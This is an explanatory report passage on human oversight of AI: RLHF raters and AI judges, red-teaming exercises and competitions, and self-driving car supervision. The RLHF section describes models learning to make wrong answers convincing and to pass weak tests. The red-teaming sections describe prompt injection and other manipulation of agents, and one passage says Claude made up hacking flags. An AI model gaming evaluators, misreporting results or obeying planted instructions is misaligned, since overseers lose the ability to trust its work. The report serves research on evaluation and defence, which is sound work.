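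The exact percentages are doubtful. Jha checked the method by repeatedly drawing random samples of comparisons and rebuilding both rankings, and at least one of the six models changed places 28% of the time. The method also gives 28% when it treats the six models as evenly spaced, but they were not. With their actual gaps, it gives 38% for the closest pair alone and about 60% for the whole ranking. It may therefore overstate the risk for ten models too, although a longer ranking has more close pairs that could swap.

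Jha also acknowledges that both datasets cover only six models and that the forecast assumes the choice of raters affects each model independently. Jha conjectures that reward models may be more vulnerable than rankings because they learn from individual labels, but did not train any.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Wu trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point. At 30%, reversing the pairs with the clearest winners left the models largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed what they had learned. Changing raters could therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on which pairs the new raters judge differently.

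### What a rater is for

Whether it makes sense to treat the experts in MultiPref as right and the crowdworkers as a cheaper approximation depends on why the developer wants people's judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. In the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide. In the evidence model, they help the developer find out a fact about the world or what a community thinks. In the authority model, they have a right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

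Each purpose calls for different people, questions and checks. The table is based on Coyne's recommendations, with evidence split into its two kinds.

| Purpose | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the developer's own labels | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral |
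| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether qualified raters agree | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement; record the spread of opinion | Whether to repeat offensive words from a popular song |
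| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to say this? | Don't expect agreement or remove dissenters | Whether to take a side in a political controversy |

InstructGPT is a clear case of extension, since OpenAI screened candidates for agreement with its researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". By contrast, Coyne classes early work at Anthropic as evidence. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

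A developer that removes raters who disagree with its staff can't also claim that the remaining raters represent the public. OpenAI's contractors would have been a poor sample of the public even without this screening. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The meaning of a disagreement in MultiPref also depends on which of the three purposes applies. A pharmacist's opinion should count for more than a crowdworker's on whether a dose is safe, but a graduate degree is no reason to give someone's opinion more weight on whether a joke is offensive. Developers should not ask raters about subjects they don't know, although some have. Two experts who disagree about an answer as a whole may agree on the facts and differ only about its style.

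Coyne therefore recommends having different raters judge accuracy, tone and offensiveness. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. The argument is philosophical, and Coyne offers no experiment to show that models trained this way would be better. It is still useful to employers, who can settle whether they need raters for extension or authority before they write a screening test. Testing for agreement with the developer works for extension but selects the wrong people for authority.

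### Persuasive wrong answers

Even a well-chosen rater needs enough time to check an answer. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained to produce answers that people with little time will approve. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged answers to questions about long stories. They had three minutes to choose between two possible answers after reading a model's argument for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it.

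RLHF made the models' answers more popular but hardly more accurate, and it made wrong answers more convincing. On the story questions, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. With a different reward model, trained on people's general preferences between chatbots, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators were no lazier after RLHF, as they used the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spent slightly longer on the programs.

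The models had become better at getting past the checks that people tend to make when they have little time. On the story questions, they invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for the wrong answer. On the programming tasks, evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests, and the training reward was designed to match this, with each program checked against only the two simplest tests. After training, some faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely on tests even more.

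Later work by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code, reran part of the experiment and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model did not receive the stories at all, so training could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

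When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it may not be the only reason for the original result. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the restrictions as realistic because people checking answers also have limited information.

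The criticism applies mainly to how Wen and colleagues trained their models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, and retrained a model in only one of the three settings. Evaluators with a few minutes did accept many persuasive wrong answers, but the experiment is no longer good evidence that normal training produces such answers, or that the effect would be as large. It also did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability, so it can't show how much extra time or expertise would have helped.

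### What AI feedback has taken over

Many preference labels no longer come from people. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes two cheaper sources of training signals. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known result or run tests on it, so nobody has to state a preference. For other tasks, a language model can judge the answers, often against a rubric. In Constitutional AI, for example, people write general principles and a model picks the answer that follows them better. Coyne notes that early studies found AI feedback much cheaper than human feedback and about as good or better on standard tests.

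AI judges still have some of the problems of human ratings. Jha gave MultiPref's comparisons to three openly available models, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha could not explain why. A developer who reports that its AI judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to say whether those humans were crowdworkers or experts. The judges also reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the two answers, so a developer should run each comparison in both orders.

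Several AI judges can also make the same mistake. Gehrmann asked models to decide whether a summary was supported by its source article. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Yet both models matched the human verdicts less closely than an older model trained specifically for the task. Stronger judges have appeared since.

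Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between two AI answers and explain their choice. Four times per participant, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many wrote a justification for the answer they had rejected. One participant chose a reply that explained the link between the name Lucifer and Venus, then praised the other reply for accurately describing Lucifer as a bright planet. The results show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a rater chose for good reasons. They don't show that the original choices were careless, because the swaps came afterwards. Presenting the same pair again later, with the order reversed, would be a better test of consistency.

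People can still add a lot when they have a way to check an answer. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 26 million preference pairs, most of which no person had checked. In an early round, they compared several ways of cleaning up the data and measured the resulting reward model's average score on standard tests. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already checked raised it 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone.

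A second comparison shows that the human work was more useful when raters had guidance and tools. Raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. This may have been chance, since Liu and colleagues' batches of data could differ by up to 0.6 points before any cleaning. Raters who also received notes on the type of task and what a good answer should contain improved it by 1.1 points. Those who followed the full procedure improved it by 3.2 points. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other AI tools, but they made the final decision themselves.

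The comparison used AI judges from 2025 and covered only one round, so the gap between people and AI may be smaller now. It still suggests that employers have less reason to pay people for quick choices between two answers, which AI judges can make by the million. People still have to do the slower work of verifying facts, producing the checked examples that guide AI judges, and testing whether those judges favour long answers or whichever answer comes first. Where human judgement is wanted for its authority, people may move from rating answers to choosing the principles that a model applies. Coyne describes a variant of Constitutional AI in which a representative group of the public, rather than the developer, chooses those principles.

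## Red-teaming: from paid crowdworkers to open competitions

Red-teamers look for faults that nobody has listed yet, so some habits of a good annotator get in the way. Annotators have to work the same way as their colleagues to keep the data consistent, but a red-teamer who does so may miss the same faults as everyone else. Red-teaming also takes unusual persistence, since entrants in a large 2025 competition succeeded only about once in every 29 attempts.

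Suppose a chatbot has 100 faults and two red-teamers each find 30 of them. If they think exactly alike, they find the same 30. If their finds are independent, the first misses 70 faults and the second finds 30% of those, or 21 on average, for a total of 51. Ten red-teamers who think exactly alike still find 30, while ten independent ones find about 97.

Most teams fall somewhere in between, because some faults are easy for everyone to find. Say 20 faults are obvious, and each red-teamer has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 80 are obscure, and the chance is 15%. Each person still finds 30 on average (18 obvious and 12 obscure), but a pair finds only 42, even if they work separately.

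The overlap between two red-teamers' lists of faults gives a rough estimate of the total. If each finds 30 faults and 9 appear on both lists, each has found 30% of the other's faults. If each has found the same share of all the faults, there are about 100. In the example with obvious faults, about 18 appear on both lists, so the estimate is only 50, half the true number. Two red-teamers who think exactly alike would find the same 30 faults, and the estimate would be 30, as if there were none left to find. Heavy overlap is therefore reassuring only if the red-teamers were likely to look in different places.

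### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks) and 17 through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations they completed, whether or not their attacks succeeded.

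Workers wrote a short plan, then talked to a chatbot and tried to make it say something harmful. At each turn the chatbot offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker scored the attack's success from 0 to 4. The task therefore combined red-teaming, preference rating and self-assessment. Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a reward model that scores how harmless a reply is. The researchers let each worker decide what counted as harmful.

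About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the crowd's 38,961 attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective workers were by scoring the harmfulness of the replies with the reward model, and found that some workers were particularly good at drawing out harmful replies.

Some workers achieved high output by reusing a single sentence and changing a word or two each time. The researchers learned little from these attacks. Ganguli and colleagues attributed the repetition to pay per task, which rewards speed. Annotators paid this way may also rush, but planted tests can catch them, whereas a red-teamer who makes hundreds of genuine but trivial attacks is harder to catch.

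The crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts also left gaps. The models' training data included computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code. In their own informal testing, they found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. They had kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they acknowledge that mentioning code or inviting more specialists might have produced such attacks.

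Three reviewers scored each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale so that the researchers could test whether people agree on what counts as success. Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original attacker. It was low partly because this measure treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. When the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no, kappa rose to 0.49 for all four raters and 0.55 for the reviewers alone. This is close to the agreement among clinicians in the Nigerian study who judged the safety of medical answers.

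### An open competition

A competition pays only some entrants, based on their results, whereas Anthropic paid people for attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Entrants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act as well as talk. The organisers hid which of 22 models each agent used. They wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and an action that the agent was supposed to refuse. In one, an agent acting as a medical clerk had to keep other patients' records private, and in another, a sales agent had to respect a legal limit on the price of insulin.

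Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed in every scenario at least once. Some entrants attacked an agent directly in conversation, while others planted instructions in material the agent would read.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the organisers divided the $171,800 in prize money. A "break" is a successful attack.

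| Prize | Total | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Most breaks, counting one per scenario on each model | $86,000 | Covering a lot of ground, with ties going to the faster entrant |
| A share of a fixed sum for each break | $45,000 | Volume |
| First to break every new scenario on a given model | $25,800 | Speed and thoroughness |
| Most distinct cases of an agent refusing a harmless request | $10,000 | Noticing excessive caution |
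| First success by a newcomer, for the first 50 | $5,000 | Trying at all |

The rules gave no extra points for a second break of the same scenario on the same model, which discouraged the shortcut that Anthropic's crowdworkers had used. They also banned automated tools and barred entrants from sharing their finds until 30 days after the competition ended. The ban on sharing protects prizes and helps keep entrants' finds independent, which the developers need.

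Open competitions don't require qualifications. The ten people with the most breaks could get a fast-tracked interview at Gray Swan or UK AISI, so the competition also served as a month-long work test. It probably favoured people with plenty of spare time who could afford to earn nothing. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people, about 8% of entrants, won money. The highest earner in the top ten received $9,262.

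The results also show the limits of counting breaks. Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, but two models joined late, so the leaders had probably broken almost every combination available to them. Only speed separated them, and speed doesn't reliably show who would find a subtle fault in a new system.

The 62,000 breaks also included repeats of the same faults. They average about 64 for each combination of model and scenario. Repeats have some value, because a developer can use many examples of a weakness to train a model against it, and two people may reach the same result by different routes. But an entrant who found one versatile method could score with it repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that successful attacks often worked on other models, and that some needed only small changes to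 work in other scenarios. A developer who wants variety has to pay for it separately. Gray Swan's much smaller *DEF CON 33* contest awarded four prizes of $250 to the submissions that most impressed the judges, and the organisers promised to reward creativity and persistence over speed.

### A few people do most of the work

Gray Swan and its partners have repeated the format. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 13 models and 464 entrants. Entrants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes.

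This is very close to Anthropic's exercise, where about 50 people also did most of the work, although the two groups had very different pay, tasks and recruitment. It weakens one of the usual arguments for open competitions, that they bring in a wider variety of people. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, which advertises the company's platform, promises access to more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team". But the number of registered users is a poor measure of variety if a few dozen of them do nearly all the work. The stronger argument for open entry is that an employer can't tell in advance who those few dozen will be.

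In the 2026 data, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks with nearly identical wording, all from one person. Between them, the attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The idea behind them was very good, but it was a single idea, so counting successful attacks can greatly overstate how many different ideas a person had.

Competitions have since become a regular part of testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of the same contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced in *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge to find new red-teamers, with a redesigned platform for "people of all backgrounds".

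### What invited experts add

Open entry worked in these competitions partly because the organisers had decided beforehand what counted as a failure. In most of the 2026 scenarios, software could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. An entrant could make the clerk open the wrong patient's record without knowing any medicine, and a judge needed little knowledge to see that it had happened.

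Other failures depend on what a reply contains, and recognising them can take specialist knowledge. If a chatbot answers a question about a dangerous microbe, a biologist can tell whether the instructions would work, whether they leave out the step that usually defeats amateurs, and whether they add anything to an ordinary textbook. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know whether their crowdworkers could evaluate the answers to questions they had asked about explosives and illegal drugs, and suggested bringing in outside organisations with the right expertise. They also point to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose red team consisted of specialists chosen for their fields.

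Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success*, ran into the same limit while labelling chatbot replies. An annotator who can program can judge whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. For requests about weapons or hacking, their guideline counted a reply as harmful if it gave the requested steps, even if the steps would not work. That rule is sensible for annotators who can't check the steps, but it measures the model's willingness to help rather than how dangerous the help is.

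In computer security, a practical test can settle some of these questions. Fortune's *Anthropic red team pushes AI models into the danger zone* (2025) reports on a talk about Claude's performance in hacking contests, where competitors prove a successful break-in by submitting a secret code called a flag. Claude beat many human competitors, but it sometimes made up flags. A layperson might have believed its account of the break-in, but the contest's check would have rejected the made-up flag. Biology has no equally quick and safe check, so an expert's reading of the reply matters more there.

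Expertise in a subject doesn't make someone good at attacking a model, so it helps to pair experts with technical people, as Chang and colleagues did. Experts are also scarce, and people with the same training may notice the same faults. The faults found by five microbiologists could overlap more than those found by a microbiologist, a nurse and a laboratory supplier, so it makes sense to invite people from neighbouring fields as well as the most senior people in one field.

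### How instructions steer the search

Whoever writes the instructions influences where red-teamers look. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on software. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples, definitions of harm and the roles people played. Some exercises assigned attacking, judging and reporting to different people. In others, red-teamers had to decide for themselves whether an attack had worked, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

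Feffer and colleagues then tested the effect of how instructions are worded. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's and the 2025 competition, into 45 versions that named different harms in more or less detail. An AI attacker followed each version to red-team five models, and another model judged the replies, of which 20,812 were usable.

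Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions had the highest rate, at 22.7%.

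The attackers were language models, so these percentages can't be applied to people. The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than the rest, because those features varied only between the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. A more robust finding is that changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, at about 1.31. When testers report few faults in a model, that result therefore depends partly on what they were looking for.

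Developers also sometimes care more about finding many different faults than about a high success rate. If all the red-teamers imitate the same example, their finds will overlap. Feffer and colleagues counted successes rather than distinct faults, so their experiment can't show whether examples widen or narrow the range of faults found. An organiser could guard against overlap by giving red-teamers different examples and leaving some with none.

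### Who should judge an attack

Red-teamers who judge whether their own attacks worked have a conflict of interest, particularly when prize money is at stake. Even without a prize, someone who has spent an hour on an attack may want to believe it worked. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had a similar conflict because they wrote their own answer keys.

Some evidence suggests that attackers see their results differently from other people. In Anthropic's exercise, agreement on a yes-or-no verdict was lower when the attacker was included (0.49) than among the reviewers alone (0.55). In the 2026 competition, entrants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, yet the judges accepted only 13% of the 67,634 submissions. Entrants probably submitted many attacks they doubted would be accepted, and the judges may have made mistakes, but it would be unwise to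 rely on an attacker's own judgment of success.

Attackers know things that a judge may miss, such as what they were trying to achieve and why a reply that looks harmless would complete a harmful plan. They also need judgement during the attack to recognise a near miss and decide whether to continue. Taking all judgement away from them would make them worse at finding faults.

These arguments are compatible if the attacker explains the find and someone else judges it. The 2025 competition worked roughly this way. AI judges gave an instant verdict, and an entrant who disagreed could appeal to human experts at UK AISI. Appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals when the AI judge wrongly accepts their attack. The organisers later applied a stricter AI judge before choosing 4,700 attacks for a permanent test. Having people check a random sample of accepted attacks would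 also have addressed this problem.

Separate judges still need to agree on what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two models. The attack success rate for each model was 4% to 5% by the researchers' own labels, but ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the automated judges. One judge made the newer model look about twice as vulnerable as the older one, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another made the older model look more vulnerable, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews.

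Some of the disagreement was about principle rather than error. A model asked for fake news might write a story too absurd to fool anyone. A red-teamer may reasonably count this as a success because the model didn't refuse, while a judge may reasonably reject it because the story isn't dangerous. The organiser has to choose between these standards before the work starts. The judge that came closest to the hand labels had written criteria to follow, although those labels came from one researcher and are not definitive.

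### What automation does and misses

Much red-teaming no longer needs a person to write each attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one model to write test questions for another, and uncovered offensive remarks about groups of people and leaks of private training data. Many current systems add a feedback loop in which an attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, a judging model scores the reply, and the attacker uses the score to revise its prompt. Feffer and colleagues needed this loop because their attacker's first attempts failed.

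Developers now use both human and automated red-teaming. Reflection tested Beam in competitions and with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI describes work with outside red-teamers and a new automated method, and says it expects stronger AI to find mistakes on a larger scale. Software can repeat thousands of attacks whenever a developer changes a model, and it spares people some exposure to disturbing material.

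Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that standard attacks are better at finding technical weaknesses than harms that depend on local norms, such as misinformation and bias. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, where automated systems have removed harmless pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech in Myanmar. They also fear that a drive for efficiency will leave people with less control over the work and fewer chances to become good at it.

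This is an argument by analogy, and Zhang and colleagues did not test people against software. Models have also improved a lot since they wrote it in early 2025. But two of the problems don't depend on how capable the attacker is. Repeated runs of one attacking model may behave like red-teamers who think alike, so a thousand runs could add less than expected. And an attacker that learns from a judge's scores will also learn the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags refusals that mention bombs as harmful, the attacker can score well by eliciting those refusals.

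Zhang and colleagues favour a hybrid in which an expert writes an attack and software produces many variations on it. The 2026 competition suggests why that might work. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with little change, and four of the five each came from a single person. Software can produce the variations cheaply, so the reason to pay people shifts from volume towards original ideas.

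## Live oversight of self-driving cars: Uber's test operator and Waymo's remote staff

An overseer has to wait for faults rather than look for them as a red-teamer does. A system that is good enough to run is nearly always right, so most of the job is paying attention while nothing goes wrong. The overseer also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation, because a warning is little help to someone who doesn't know what is in the next lane. When a fault occurs, the overseer may have only a second or two to do the right thing. Unlike an annotator, who can reread an item after losing concentration, the overseer may not get a second look.

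### Why watching is hard

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reported his experiments in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. The volunteers knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, so ignorance and distraction don't explain it. The percentages don't carry over to driving, because a road is more interesting than a blank dial.

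Automation complacency is a different problem: watching an automatic system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between good and poor spells caught about four-fifths. People missed very few failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so complacency seems to depend on having something else to do.

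Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why better technology doesn't solve the problem. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation is working. The person also still has to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Skills fade without practice, yet the person needs more skill than usual when taking over, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants and drew on earlier research rather than a new experiment. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, which an overseer who has to take over suddenly can't do.

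### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

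| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and each switch discards the record of her movement | Still looking down |
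| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. If the danger remained after a second, the car would brake hard, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber was in effect reducing the software's false alarms by relying on the operator to catch the real dangers. In Baum and Laux's terms, she was a switch, since the car would carry on unless she acted.

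An attentive operator could probably have noticed the pedestrian and responded in time. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was where a driver would normally look. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to do this, while Uber's operator had about one.

### What the operator knew and where she looked

Uber instructed the operator to watch both the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and log unusual events on a tablet. Her three weeks of training included practice on a closed track where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking, followed by written and driving tests and a week with a mentor. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB ruled out inexperience, lack of knowledge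 and fatigue as causes.

Uber's test operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no activity. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

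About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was about to hand back control. The operator took control three seconds later, then logged the event and switched the system on again. She responded promptly to that alert, but before the crash she had to notice the danger without one. The two events are only partly comparable, because the earlier handover was not an emergency.

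The vigilance decrement doesn't explain the operator's behaviour well. Mackworth's volunteers were trying to watch and got worse at it, but she was streaming the show before the car reached a public road. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That fits, because she had seen the car complete the route many times, and complacency seems to depend on a competing task, which the show supplied. But complacency is an inference about her state of mind, and she was also breaking a rule she had been taught in her first week.

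### The design of the job

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made logging simple enough for one person, and removed the second operator so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to log events, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she used a phone.

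Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had no disciplinary record, and she received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than attention to the road.

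Uber had also removed a technical safeguard by switching off, in self-driving mode, the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance, but independent track tests also found that the system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

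The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The operator chose to watch a show, and a different choice would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. But Uber had also designed a job in which one person's lapse could be fatal, and it already knew from the other 18 cases that operators used their phones. A more conscientious operator would have reduced the risk but not corrected the design.

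Uber changed both the job and the car before it resumed testing in December 2018:

- It put a second person back in each car, so that the one in the driver's seat no longer had to log events.
- A new camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor.
- Nobody may spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two. The old limit was ten hours, with a break after four and a half.
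- Volvo's emergency braking stays on, and Uber's own software no longer delays braking.
- Uber cut the maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

The chime may be the most important change to supervision. It would have sounded during the 26.5-second look, more than 20 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor would have received a report. The shorter stints probably help less, since Mackworth's volunteers were already missing more signals after half an hour.

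Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Its overseers work in distant offices and answer requests that the software sends when a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane. They don't watch the cars continuously.

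Much of what is public about this work comes from an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and published their replies. The replies include those from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company that took over Uber's self-driving division. The companies were describing their own operations to a critic, and they left out a good deal.

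As of February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars making more than 400,000 trips a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. These numbers have probably changed, because Waymo was operating in six US cities then and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

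Waymo won't disclose how often its cars ask for help, but published figures show the most help they could be getting. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which over 400,000 trips averages at most about 106 seconds per trip. People therefore can't be guiding the cars for most of the journey, though every trip could still include one or more brief requests.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, agents handle simple requests, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean, and harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. They can't steer, brake or accelerate. The software stays in control while it waits, can reject the advice, and usually resolves the question before an agent answers. On average, agents answer in "a matter of seconds". A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way from the US centres and 250 from abroad.

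Waymo's Event Response Team, a senior group based only in the United States, deals with collisions, police, passengers and towing. Its members can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said it had used this function only in training. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. This work requires staying calm and speaking clearly more than concentrating for long periods.

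Remote staff have different duties at other companies. Tesla's agents can take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet as well as answering requests. Applicants therefore can't tell much from the job title alone about the skills they need.

### Answering a request is a different skill

A Waymo agent doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, because the car's request alerts them, and Uber's operator had no such signal. But the agent has to understand an unfamiliar scene in seconds, answer the question, and move on to another car, perhaps in another city. The plant operators Bainbridge described took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a process they already knew. The agent's attention may wander, but the greater risk is that they will quickly misread the scene in a way that seems plausible.

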